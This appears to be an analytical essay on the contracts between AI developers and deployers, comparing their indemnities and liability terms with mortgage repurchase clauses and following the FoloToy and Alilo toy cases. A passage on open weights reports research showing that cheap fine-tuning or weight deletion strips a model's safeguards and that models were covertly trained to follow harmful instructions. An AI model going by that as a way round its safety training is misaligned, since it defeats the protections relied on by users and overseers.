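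Three contracts are a small sample, but *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 products, which research assistants collected between January and May 2025. The study started with a list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites and a list of products that interested a technology law firm's clients. At least two assistants read each set of terms, and Newman and Sawicki settled any differences.

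Of the 86 products, 75 require the user to indemnify the provider. Breach of the terms triggers 85 percent of these clauses, and the user's content triggers 75 percent. Use of the service in general triggers 80 percent, or 60 products, so about 70 percent of all 86 products make users pay for some lawsuits even when they haven't breached the terms. Only 10 clauses list the AI's output as a trigger, but a clause that covers use in general would usually cover output anyway. On this evidence, OpenAI's broad wording of May 2025 is closer to the norm than Anthropic's.

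Newman and Sawicki focus mainly on copyright and describe how the user's warranties and indemnity work together. The terms of seventy-two products require users to vouch for something related to copyright, and half of those require users to promise that their use of the service will not infringe anyone's rights. A user cannot easily tell whether an image a model has just produced resembles a protected one. If it does, the user has unintentionally broken the promise, and the provider can demand compensation. Mortgage sellers also made flat promises, but they could check many of the facts first.

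The sample leaves out much of the market where deployers buy models. Newman and Sawicki excluded the cloud AI services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and OctoAI because they raised different copyright questions. They also left out four business products, including IBM Watson, that typically rely on private contracts alongside any public terms. The figure of 75 out of 86 is therefore weak evidence of what large companies agree to in negotiated contracts.

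The study is better evidence about deployers' contracts with their users. Many of the products are applications such as Canva and Jasper, whose customers are ordinary users rather than software companies. These providers are in much the same position as the firm with the letter-writing tool, and most of them ask their users for the same kind of indemnity that developers ask of deployers. An indemnity can make people more careful only if they know about it, and most users of these products probably don't. Newman and Sawicki cite an earlier study in which only 0.2 percent of internet users clicked through to the terms. Even knowing may not be enough, since many mortgage lenders were careless although they knew they might have to buy back bad loans.

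## Whether ordinary software contracts explain the same terms

Software companies sold products "as is", capped their liability at the fees the customer paid and asked customers to cover certain lawsuits long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic may simply have copied these terms. If so, the reasoning that led mortgage buyers to demand repurchase clauses does not explain their contracts.

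### Terms that software companies already used

*The Terms They Are A-Changin'* (Bradshaw, Millard and Walden, 2011) reports a 2010 survey of 31 standard contracts from 27 cloud providers. Most of the providers, including every US one, excluded liability for damage arising from the use of their services. Where they could not fully exclude it, they very often capped it at what the customer had paid over a set period, typically one month. The 12-month caps in AI contracts are more generous to customers. Some cloud providers also reserved the right to close an account for violating an acceptable use policy, the forerunner of an AI usage policy.

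Customer indemnities were familiar too. Amazon's cloud agreement, for example, made customers cover lawsuits over their end users' activity years before generative AI. ACC's *Moving to the Cloud?*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that the liability limits in cloud contracts usually don't apply to indemnities, as in the AI contracts.

The same pattern appears in licenses for packaged software. Hillman and Barakat, in *Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age*, found that virtually all the sellers they sampled advertised the quality of their software on their websites and then disclaimed those promises in the license. A study of 264 mass-market licenses found that 39 percent had at least one term change materially between 2003 and 2010, and that the average license became more favorable to the seller, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Marotta-Wurgler & Taylor on Changes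 in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*. Anthropic and OpenAI have continued this trend by making small changes that disadvantage their deployers.

Disclaimers may persist partly because a seller that disclaims a warranty gets no claims under it, and so never learns what offering it would cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler illustrate this with a simple model in *Learning in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*. Suppose a warranty is worth $10 to each customer and will cost the seller either $5 or $15 in claims. A seller considering only this year's sales will offer it if the chance of the lower cost is better than one in two. A seller planning for two years should offer it if the chance is better than one in three, because it can drop the warranty in the second year if claims prove expensive.

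Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler tested this on the same 264 licenses. In their preliminary results, sellers more often revised the terms they could learn about from experience. The licenses were for mass-market software, so they are only a rough guide to contracts between businesses. Still, a developer that has never covered misuse is in the same position as the seller with the disclaimer.

### How AI vendors differ from other software vendors

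Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford Law School, compares AI contracts with contracts for software as a service (SaaS), software that customers rent online. Its figures come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. Blake's *AI Vendor Contracts Claim Broad Data Rights in 92%* (2026) dates the study to March 2025.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | SaaS vendors |
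|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor's indemnity for intellectual-property claims | 33% | No figure given |

Mack draws on a database of thousands of technology contracts but does not say how many were AI contracts or how TermScout chose them. Suppose there were 50, chosen at random. Chance could then move the 88 percent figure by about 9 points either way and the 38 percent figure by about 13, which is enough to explain the differences in caps. It could move the two 17 percent figures by about 10 points, much less than the gaps of 19 and 25 points. So only the missing promises about performance and compliance seem to need an explanation, and even those gaps could reflect an unusual selection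 of vendors.

Vendors argue that AI's behavior varies too much for a firm performance warranty. They are probably reluctant to promise legal compliance for a similar reason, since legislatures are still writing many of the laws that would apply. The largest developers are less cautious than the vendors in the sample. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and SpaceXSI's terms both contain a documentation warranty, and Anthropic promises to comply with the laws that apply to providing its service.

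These differences make AI contracts less like mortgage contracts. A loan buyer received dozens of factual promises from the seller, while the typical AI customer in TermScout's data receives fewer than an ordinary software customer. The first prediction, that the weaker firm would make a broad promise, would probably have come true even if repurchase clauses had never existed. Mack gives no figures for customer indemnities, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether AI vendors demand more protection against misuse than other software companies do. A clause copied from an old software form could still fail as the mortgage clauses did if the deployer that signed it cannot pay.

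### The promise to cover copyright claims

Most AI vendors at first disclaimed all responsibility for outputs, according to *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content*, by the law firm Proskauer. Then in June 2022 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, agreed to cover some infringement claims over code from its Copilot assistant, but only for customers who used a filter that blocks copies of public code. Adobe and Shutterstock made similar promises for their image generators in mid-2023.

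Sellers of general-purpose AI followed within a few months. Microsoft announced its promise on September 7, 2023, IBM on September 28, Google on October 12, OpenAI in November and Anthropic on December 19. Mollod (2024) wrote in *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* that by then this protection had become standard for certain business customers. TermScout's 33 percent suggests that such protection was much less common among smaller vendors.

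Microsoft's executives gave customers' worries as a reason for its copyright promise. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Smith and Nowbar (2023) added that the company had defended customers against patent claims for roughly two decades. Google's promise had two parts, covering training data and outputs. In *Shared fate*, Suggs and Venables (2023) called the training data part "not a new protection" because Google's standard indemnity already included it, but customers had asked for explicit confirmation. IPWatchdog's *Cloud Services Indemnification Promises and Pitfalls* (2017) had already described such indemnities as common among cloud providers. Software custom therefore also explains part of the copyright promise. The newer part was the coverage for outputs, which customers help to create by writing the prompts.

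This promise is the closest AI counterpart to a mortgage seller's warranty, because the developer guarantees something about its product that the customer cannot easily check. The cap on liability does not apply, and Anthropic must pay even if it did not know that an output copied someone's work, much as a mortgage seller was liable for a forged payslip it had believed was real.

However, Anthropic also disclaims any warranty that its service does not infringe. It promises only to defend the customer and pay the judgment if someone sues. *AI 代理人數據侵權風險轉嫁用戶 新創簽約須關注賠償條款* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that a customer with a warranty can claim as soon as the vendor's statement proves false, while an indemnity is of no use until there is a lawsuit. A loan buyer with a warranty could return a misdescribed loan while the borrower was still paying, but a deployer with only an indemnity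 that finds copied text in its product before anyone complains must replace it at its own expense.

### When the copyright promise does not apply

OpenAI lists six exclusions for customers who build on its models, and Anthropic also lists six, in addition to the general exclusion for the customer's own wrongdoing. The two lists partly overlap.

| What happened | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
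|---|---|---|
| The customer changed the output | Excluded | Excluded to the extent the claim arises from the change |
| The customer combined the output with other products | Excluded | Excluded to the extent the claim arises from the combination |
| Someone disabled or ignored safety, filtering or citation features | Excluded, even if it was the customer's user | No separate exclusion |
| The customer knew, or should have known, about the infringement | Excluded, and the same applies to the customer's users | Excluded to the extent the claim arises from that use |
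| The claim concerns the customer's inputs | Excluded if the customer or its users had no right to use them | Excluded to the extent the claim arises from them |
| The claim concerns a trademark used in trade | Excluded | Excluded |
| The output contains a patented invention that someone then uses | No separate exclusion | Excluded |

OpenAI's sixth exclusion covers content from other companies' products. OpenAI also gives no indemnity for test versions of its services or for Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions.

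The words "to the extent" could save a deployer a lot of money. Suppose a publisher wins $400,000 from a software firm because letters from the firm's tool reproduce the publisher's templates. An arbitrator finds that three-quarters of the claim arises from text the model wrote and the rest from a letterhead design the firm added. If Anthropic supplied the model, it would pay $300,000, but if OpenAI did, it could argue that it owes nothing because the firm combined the output with its own product.

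Nearly every deployer combines the model with other software, since that is the point of buying access to it. Read literally, the exclusion for such combinations would leave these customers with little of the promise, so an arbitrator might well reject OpenAI's argument. The exclusion for changed outputs has a similar problem, because a subscriber who corrects a few words in a letter has modified the output.

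The copyright promise differs from the mortgage clauses because it has an exclusion for disabled safety features. A loan buyer kept its rights even if it never opened the loan files, but an OpenAI customer can lose its protection by ignoring a filter. Smith and Nowbar defended Microsoft's similar condition as an incentive for everyone to respect copyright. The exclusion gives both sides a reason to be careful, although a deployer may lose its protection because of something a subscriber did.

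### Why copyright and not misuse

Customer demand best explains the timing. The five general-purpose sellers made their promises within four months, and neither the technology nor copyright law changed enough in that time to explain the rush. A developer that made no such promise would have had to tell nervous buyers why its rivals were willing to protect them and it was not.

A lack of demand does not explain why developers cover only intellectual property claims. Fenwick's *Indemnifying for AI Output*, a guide for startups from another law firm, reports that corporate buyers now also ask their AI suppliers to cover biased or harmful outputs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms still offer no such cover.

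Another possible reason is that developers create the copyright risk when they choose the training data, which customers never see. Google's list of indemnified services supports this. The models it names for Google's main AI platform are all Google's own, although Google's cloud also sells Claude. 何 reports that small vendors that build on other companies' models often refuse broad indemnities because they do not control the training data. Customers are advised to ask these vendors to pass on the developer's indemnity.

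But training also affects how readily a model impersonates a bank and how often it invents accusations about real people. Loeb & Loeb's *ChatGPT to Indemnify Business Customers for Copyright Claims* (2023) noted that OpenAI's original promise seemed to leave out defamation, which can happen without any misuse. If developers covered every risk they created in training, they would cover defamation too.

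Promising to defend customers against copyright claims also looked cheap. When Google announced its promise, Insurance Journal (2023) reported that lawsuits over generative AI had generally targeted the companies that owned the systems rather than individual users. Developers already had to defend their use of training data in court, so defending customers as well added little to their expected legal costs. They had no comparable reason to think misuse claims would be rare, and no record of paying such claims to help them set a price.

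Insurers' behavior is weaker evidence that misuse is the harder risk to price. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a growing gap in cover for AI losses. But Fenwick warns that a policy may exclude infringement claims as well as claims over false outputs. Insurers may therefore be wary of both risks. If so, the low expected cost of copyright claims in 2023 mattered more than whether it was easy to calculate.

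The range of possible harm is a stronger reason to exclude misuse. Copyright infringement causes a familiar kind of harm, financial loss to the owner, although a claim over many works can be very large. Misuse can range from the theft of a pension to a cyberattack on a hospital. A developer that promised unlimited cover for every deployer's users could face losses greater than its assets. Prompt-to-Voice is a small example of the same caution, since a tool that generates voices can obviously be used to imitate people.

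Misuse is also usually deliberate, and developers already refuse to cover infringement that the customer knew about. That is a good reason not to protect the swindler who wrote to the retired teacher, but a much weaker one for denying protection to the software firm if it had screened its subscribers carefully.

Developers probably covered copyright claims because customers wanted that coverage and it cost little, and they probably did not cover misuse because they feared very large losses. The mortgage clauses rest on the principle that the party best able to prevent a loss should pay for it, which fits the copyright promise better than the misuse terms.

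### What large customers have won

The software evidence also casts doubt on the idea that bargaining power explains the standard terms. Marotta-Wurgler (2008), in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, compared 647 software licenses and found little evidence that sellers facing weak competition imposed more one-sided terms. Kearns (2014), in *Cloud Computing*, explains more simply that cloud providers seldom negotiated because they sold standardized services at low prices. Negotiating an indemnity could easily cost more than a small customer pays in a year.

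Bargaining power matters more for large customers. *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012) reported that provider liability was among the most negotiated terms in cloud computing, and predicted that concessions in large deals would filter down to standard contracts. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some software providers have accepted "super caps" (higher liability limits for particular kinds of loss) on data protection claims. They very rarely accept unlimited liability.

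AI developers seem to bargain in a similar way. About two years after ChatGPT's release, two Goodwin lawyers reported in an article for IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that only the largest customers got individually negotiated deals. Customers who paid more could also get higher caps on the developer's liability and limits on their own liability. Limits on the customer's liability could matter a great deal for misuse if they applied to the customer's indemnity, but the lawyers give no example in which they did.

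There is little public evidence that private customers won wider cover in 2025 or 2026. Fenwick reports more requests for it, but advises AI startups to tie their indemnities to the fees paid and to exclude misuse by customers. Sweeney (2026) still complains in a December 2 opinion article, *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, that vendors transfer risk to their customers.

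Anthropic has slightly widened its standard promise. Its original terms covered patents, trade secrets, trademarks and copyright, and the November 2026 version covers any intellectual-property right. If large customers had commonly obtained protection against misuse, some of it might have reached the standard terms by now, as happened in the cloud market. But a bank with such protection would have little reason to publish it, and the developer would have even less.

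## What developers control after the sale, and how they enforce their terms

Most deployers accept losses from misuse because the standard contracts require it. This reduces misuse only to the extent that deployers can prevent it. A developer that hosts its own model keeps much more control after a sale than a loan buyer had, so it can prevent much of the misuse itself.

### Who can do what

A developer hosts a model if it runs the model itself and customers send requests over the internet. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that a hosting developer can review an account's behavior and revoke its access. The developer can also retrain the model or add a filter, which changes the product for every customer at once. The deployer decides what its product is for and who may buy it, writes the standing instructions that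 go to the model with each request, and can check who its users are.

A loan buyer could inspect a loan before paying for it, but could not change how the lender had made it.

| | Developer that hosts its model | Deployer | Loan buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Trains and tests the model | Tests the model in its own product | Inspects the loan file |
| After the sale | Can retrain the model or add safeguards for everyone | Can change its own instructions and filters | Cannot change how the lender made the loan |
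| Watching for trouble | Sees requests from many deployers, but often not who wrote them | Can ask its users who they are and what they want | Sees whether the borrower pays |
| Stopping it | Can cut off a deployer | Can cut off a single user | Can stop buying from the lender, but needs the repurchase clause to return the loan |

Neither the software firm nor Anthropic can see every sign of misuse. Henderson and Lemley ask how anyone could stop a model from writing a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up money or passwords) when the email looks identical to a harmless one. The message that cost the retired teacher her savings might have been proper if a bank employee had written it. The software firm could have asked whether its subscriber worked for a bank. Anthropic might have noticed similar requests arriving through several deployers' accounts, a pattern no single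 deployer could see.

To watch for abuse, the developer may also have to read confidential material, which some customers will not accept. SpaceXSI lets deployers opt out of having it keep records of conversations, but a deployer that does so loses some of the developer's help in catching dishonest users.

Developers do not try to prevent every use their terms forbid. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though the developers' terms ruled out professional advice. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, but where such a gap exists, the deployer has to answer for a use that the developer has prohibited and not blocked.

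### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

Economists have a standard model for accidents that two parties can help to prevent. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

x + y + p(x, y)H

Here x is the developer's spending on care, y is the deployers' spending, p is the chance of harm and H is the size of the harm. The chance depends on what both sides spend, and the expected harm is p times H. Each side should keep spending as long as another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.

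Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same model, and each has a 2 percent chance every year of a misuse case that does $250,000 of harm. The expected harm is $5,000 a year per deployer, or $5 million in total. The developer could fix the model for $1 million a year, or each deployer could spend $3,000 a year on its own filter. Either precaution would cut each deployer's annual chance of a misuse case to 0.2 percent, and using both would not reduce it further.

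| Who acts | Developer's spending | Deployers' spending | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Every deployer | $0 | $3 million | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |
| The developer | $1 million | $0 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Everyone | $1 million | $3 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |

The fix saves $2 million compared with the filters, because the developer pays for it once, while each of the 1,000 deployers would have to build its own filters. The filters would be cheaper only with 333 or fewer deployers. Mortgage buyers had no comparable saving, because calling about one borrower's income did not help them check the next borrower's. Checking 1,000 loans therefore cost about 1,000 times as much as checking one.

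If an indemnity makes the deployers pay for all the harm, each one builds the filter, because spending $3,000 cuts its expected bill by $4,500. The developer would gain nothing from spending $1 million to fix the model, so it doesn't. The total cost is $3.5 million. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would fix the model, and the total would be $1.5 million.

The two sides could also share the losses, but the developer's share would have to be large enough to make it take care. A filter costs a deployer $3,000, which is exactly what it saves a deployer that bears two-thirds of the harm. If the developer bears less than a third, deployers still build filters, and the developer can leave the work to them. If it bears more than a third, deployers stop building them, and the developer can avoid more than $1.5 million in losses by spending $1 million. The one-third threshold depends on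 the invented figures, but in general a developer that bears only a small part of the losses may take no more care than one that bears none.

Prices could solve the problem without any change to the contract. In the example, each deployer would pay up to $3,000 extra for a model that made its filter unnecessary, and the developer would need only $1,000 from each to cover the cost of the fix. For this to work, deployers must expect claims, be able to pay them and know which model is safer. Mortgage investors did not distinguish safer bonds from riskier ones, since bonds with more misreported loans did not pay higher yields. Unlike those investors, deployers can try the product before they buy it, although a short trial may not reveal a rare failure.

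A developer also has reasons to be careful apart from the indemnity. It may want to protect its reputation, or expect to pay some victims itself when deployers cannot reimburse it. The indemnity weakens the developer's financial incentive to be careful but does not remove it.

Deployers can check users' ages more cheaply than the developer can. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 deployers sell products that attract children, and a reliable check costs each of them $4,000, or $200,000 in total. The developer does not deal with the end users, so it would need a system covering all 1,000 products, including those for accountants. If that system cost $1 million, leaving the checks to the 50 deployers would save $800,000 and spare the accountants from proving their age.

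Some precautions need both companies. A toy maker can tell without any age check that a teddy bear will talk to small children, but it may be unable to make the underlying model suitable for them. The developer could ask the toy maker what the product is and then apply stricter safeguards to its account.

### When the developer gives up control

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can no longer see or filter their requests, or cut anyone off. It can release a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. In this respect, an open-weight release is the closest AI equivalent of a completed loan sale.

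Unlike a loan buyer, the new holder of a model can change it. One way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research in which fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards at fairly low cost and left most of its abilities intact. Henderson and Lemley cite a study in which deleting 3 percent of a model's weights removed its safeguards.

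Modification can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques that improve a model after its main training. Most of the techniques it examined raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A small company could therefore make a released model considerably more dangerous than the version the developer tested. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

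A deployer that deliberately removes safeguards is the party that could most easily have prevented the harm, by leaving them in place. But the developer chose to publish the weights when it could have hosted the model. If it knew that people could remove the safeguards for a few dollars, some of the resulting harm was a foreseeable consequence of that choice.

Fine-tuning on the developer's own service is harder to classify, because the deployer changes the model while the developer continues to host it. According to Henderson and Lemley, researchers spent less than a dollar on OpenAI's fine-tuning service to produce a version of ChatGPT without safety guardrails. Williams and colleagues describe another experiment in which researchers used the same kind of access to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. They also cite a finding that harmless training data can accidentally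 weaken a model's safeguards.

Suppose the software firm fine-tunes a hosted model on 5,000 polite business letters and unintentionally makes it more likely to impersonate a bank. The firm would probably not think to test for this and may be unable to fix it. The developer could design one set of safety tests, run it on every customer's modified model, and spread the design cost across all its customers. The accident model therefore assigns much of this risk to the developer, even though the firm made the change.

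The two companies might disagree about whether the modification caused the harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified examples of harm from modified models, and suggest that this may be partly because the cause is hard to prove. The evidence could still be better than it was for mortgages, where investors had to work out what a house had been worth years earlier. An investigator with both versions of a model could send them the same requests many times and compare how often each gave a harmful answer. This would show how much the modification had raised the risk, but not whether the original model would have produced the particular message that hurt someone.

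Williams and colleagues expect governments will have to make the original developers reduce these risks, for example by restricting which modifications customers can make. They are less sure about regulating the companies that modify models, because those companies are numerous and varied and often know only part of how the model was built. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify the models, grew from about 1,000 customer organizations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

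### Doubts about the usage rules

Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of the restrictions developers place on their models. A license normally gives permission to use something that the licensor owns. Developers probably do not own a copyright in their models' outputs, and the weights may be too functional for copyright to protect. A developer can rely on an ordinary contract instead, but some US courts refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying what copyright law allows people to copy. A contract also binds only the people who agree to it, and someone who finds a model's output online has not agreed to the developer's terms.

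These problems are most serious for open-weight models, where a license may be the developer's only remaining means of control. They matter less for the indemnities in hosted services. A deployer has to accept the developer's terms to open an account, so there is normally a contract, and an indemnity is a promise to pay for lawsuits rather than a restriction on copying. The developer can also close the account without going to court.

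By December 2024, Henderson and Lemley had found developers enforcing their terms only by suspending accounts. No developer had sought monetary penalties or a court order against someone who broke its terms. Henderson and Lemley thought there were perfect test cases, such as suits against people who used open-weight image generators to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco city attorney sued the owners of websites that offered this service, but the developers of the image generators did not.

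Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers' uncertainty about winning explains the lack of lawsuits. They do not think legal costs explain it, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. Their explanation is fairly convincing for open-weight licenses but weaker for indemnities, which have a firmer legal basis. Developers may instead have had few misuse losses to pass on, or have preferred to keep their customers.

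The finding is consistent with the second prediction, that the central firm seldom enforces the promise while business grows. But the evidence is limited because it is two years old, and a developer may have claimed an indemnity from a deployer since then. It also would not include a claim made in private arbitration.

### A suspended toy maker

OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a toy company in Singapore, for violating its policies after a consumer group published its tests of the company's teddy bear, Kumma, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The group, the US PIRG Education Fund, reported in November 2025 that Kumma, which ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had discussed sexual fetishes with its researchers and told them how to light matches.

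FoloToy took its toys off the market, spent about a week reviewing them and began selling them again before the end of the month. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Landymore noted in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the web page where owners choose the bear's AI also listed OpenAI's newest models. Neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy continued to advertise GPT-5.1.

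FoloToy's advertising may have been false. In a later article, *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore suggests that FoloToy may instead have opened a new account under a different name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI could close a new account if it found one, but suspending an account has no effect on a model the customer has already downloaded.

OpenAI did not need a court order to suspend FoloToy, and did so within days. But suspension is a much weaker threat than Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's refusal to buy a lender's loans. FoloToy could replace OpenAI quickly because it already let its customers choose among several companies' models.

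The menu of models also provides some evidence about who was at fault. When PIRG's researchers switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral, the bear told them where to find knives, pills and matches. Either both developers' models had the same weakness or FoloToy's safeguards were poor, and quite possibly both. Kumma did better in PIRG's 2026 tests, cutting off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). But FoloToy said it had both strengthened its filters and changed models, so the improvement does not show which company could have prevented the problem more cheaply.

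PIRG's complaint rested on the bear's conversations with PIRG's own researchers. OpenAI would have had a loss to pass on to FoloToy only if someone had sued OpenAI over the bear. The case therefore doesn't test OpenAI's indemnity, and it can't count as an example of a developer forgiving a customer's debt.

A developer may not have an account to suspend. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, the maker of a talking toy rabbit, and had seen no activity from Alilo's internet domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. If the rabbit did use an OpenAI model, its requests may have reached OpenAI through another company's account. Alilo promised a review after PIRG's 2025 tests, but the rabbit gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026. It also told researchers where to find bleach and plastic bags.

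### Checking customers before they start

PIRG also tested how easily someone could buy access to a model for a children's product. It reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then used its developer access on three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

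Asking who a product is for costs a developer almost nothing, so the accident model strongly supports asking. The answer is useful only if the developer acts on it, for instance by applying stricter safeguards. Some applicants will lie, as borrowers and brokers did about income on low-documentation loans, but a false answer would give the developer a clear reason to close the account, and an honest toy maker would get help it needs. Banning a use without asking about it is less useful. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's models.

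OpenAI checks some customers much more thoroughly. In May 2026, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for companies that defend critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes it as the most permissive model in OpenAI's cybersecurity range, with stronger identity checks and controls on each account. A request to break into a computer network may be legitimate if it comes from the network's owner but criminal if it comes from anyone else. The model cannot reliably tell the difference from the words alone, so OpenAI checks the customer before relaxing the safeguards.

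Developers can afford such checks for a small group of partners, but the checks would be much harder to carry out for thousands of small deployers that each pay a few hundred dollars a year. Approval can also become a formality, as it did in the mortgage trade, where New Century approved nearly 50,000 brokers.

Governments can impose restrictions too. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that two weeks later the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. At about the same time, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, which it called a temporary step. By contrast, no loan buyer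 could have withdrawn a defective type of mortgage from every borrower in a day. But the restrictions came from concern about cybersecurity, so they do not support the fifth prediction, that a developer will restrict its customers after suffering losses.

*Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, from November 20, 2026, OpenAI would screen outside services that give users direct access to its models. This screening could help in cases like Alilo's, where a developer cannot see who is behind the requests, if the requests come through a reseller that OpenAI now has to approve. It would support the fifth prediction only if a costly claim had prompted it. Anthropic's regional rules on who may use Claude, which took effect on November 12, are even weaker evidence for that prediction.

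A retailer can also remove an unsafe product, whichever developer supplied the model. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon now requires brands that sell AI toys to get its approval first and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. The advocacy group Fairplay said that Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, including Alilo. A toy maker can evade a developer's ban by changing models, but that does not get it back onto Amazon. Fairplay added that Amazon had missed a few AI toys and had not explained how it would decide which brands to approve.

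## Lawsuits that reach the developer despite the contract

Suspending a toy maker's account or taking its bear off Amazon may prevent further harm, but it does not compensate anyone already hurt. Injured people usually have to sue for compensation, and the contract between a developer and a deployer does not stop them from suing the developer.

The retired teacher would sue under tort law, which requires people to compensate those they wrongfully injure, even without a contract between them. The software firm's indemnity would not block her claim. It would only let Anthropic recover its costs from the firm afterwards, if the firm could pay.

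She would have to win first, however, and tort law makes that difficult for someone who has lost only money.

### The legal routes to a developer

Negligence is the broadest route. Choi, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), explains that a victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the law recognizes that kind of harm. Bodily injury and property damage qualify, but courts often dismiss claims for money lost without any physical damage, known as pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer. Under current doctrine the developer owes that consumer no duty of care, and Ramakrishnan wants courts to create one.

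Product liability has much the same limit in most of the United States. A developer therefore risks more when someone is killed or physically injured than when someone loses money to fraud. A $5 million judgment for victims of impersonation is less likely than the same judgment over an AI toy that injured a child. But even a failed claim costs money to defend, and the indemnity covers that cost too.

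Four ways of suing the developer matter most when the harm comes through a deployer's product. They differ in how much a user's misuse, or a later change to the model, protects the developer from liability.

| Route | What the victim must show | If a user misused the model | If someone modified the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care | The developer may still be liable if it should have foreseen that kind of misuse | The developer has a stronger defense if the changed model behaves very differently |
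| Product liability | The model is a product, and a defect in it caused the harm | Abnormal use can defeat the claim | The user's alteration can defeat the claim |
| Component supply | The developer's component was defective, or the developer took a substantial part in building it into a defective product | Abnormal use can defeat the claim | The supplier of a sound component is usually not liable for what another firm made with it |
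| Agency | One party caused the harm while acting for another | The claim is weak if the harmful act had nothing to do with the assigned task | The claim is weak once the model has left the developer's control |

Almost any developer can foresee that someone will use its model for fraud, so if foreseeability were the only test, developers would be liable for nearly every misuse. Courts avoid this by deciding that some businesses owe no duty. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers need not check that their customers have valid driver's licenses. But Florida's highest court has held that anyone who possesses anthrax must guard against a thief who might kill someone with it. The car rulings are the closer analogy for a model that drafts letters, while the anthrax ruling better fits one that could help design a pathogen.

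US courts have not settled whether software is a product. If it is, a victim may not have to prove negligence, although the usual tests for a defective design are often close to a negligence test. Some of those tests also protect customers better than outsiders. After someone made fertilizer into a weapon, a federal appeals court rejected a victim's claim against the manufacturer because the fertilizer was as safe as a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, people harmed by letters that a model wrote could lose their claims against its developer if the model worked as its buyers expected.

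Modification protects a developer best when another organization has changed its own copy of the model. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university receives a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases. The university may be liable for a wrong diagnosis, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would blame the developer unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own service probably has a weaker defense, because it could have tested the modified model.

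The legal route also affects whether the developer can recover its loss from the deployer, because an indemnity like Anthropic's excludes some of the developer's own wrongdoing. Anthropic could probably pass on to the deployer a product liability judgment that required no proof of fault, but probably not a judgment for knowingly helping the deployer do harm.

### Google and the Character.AI app

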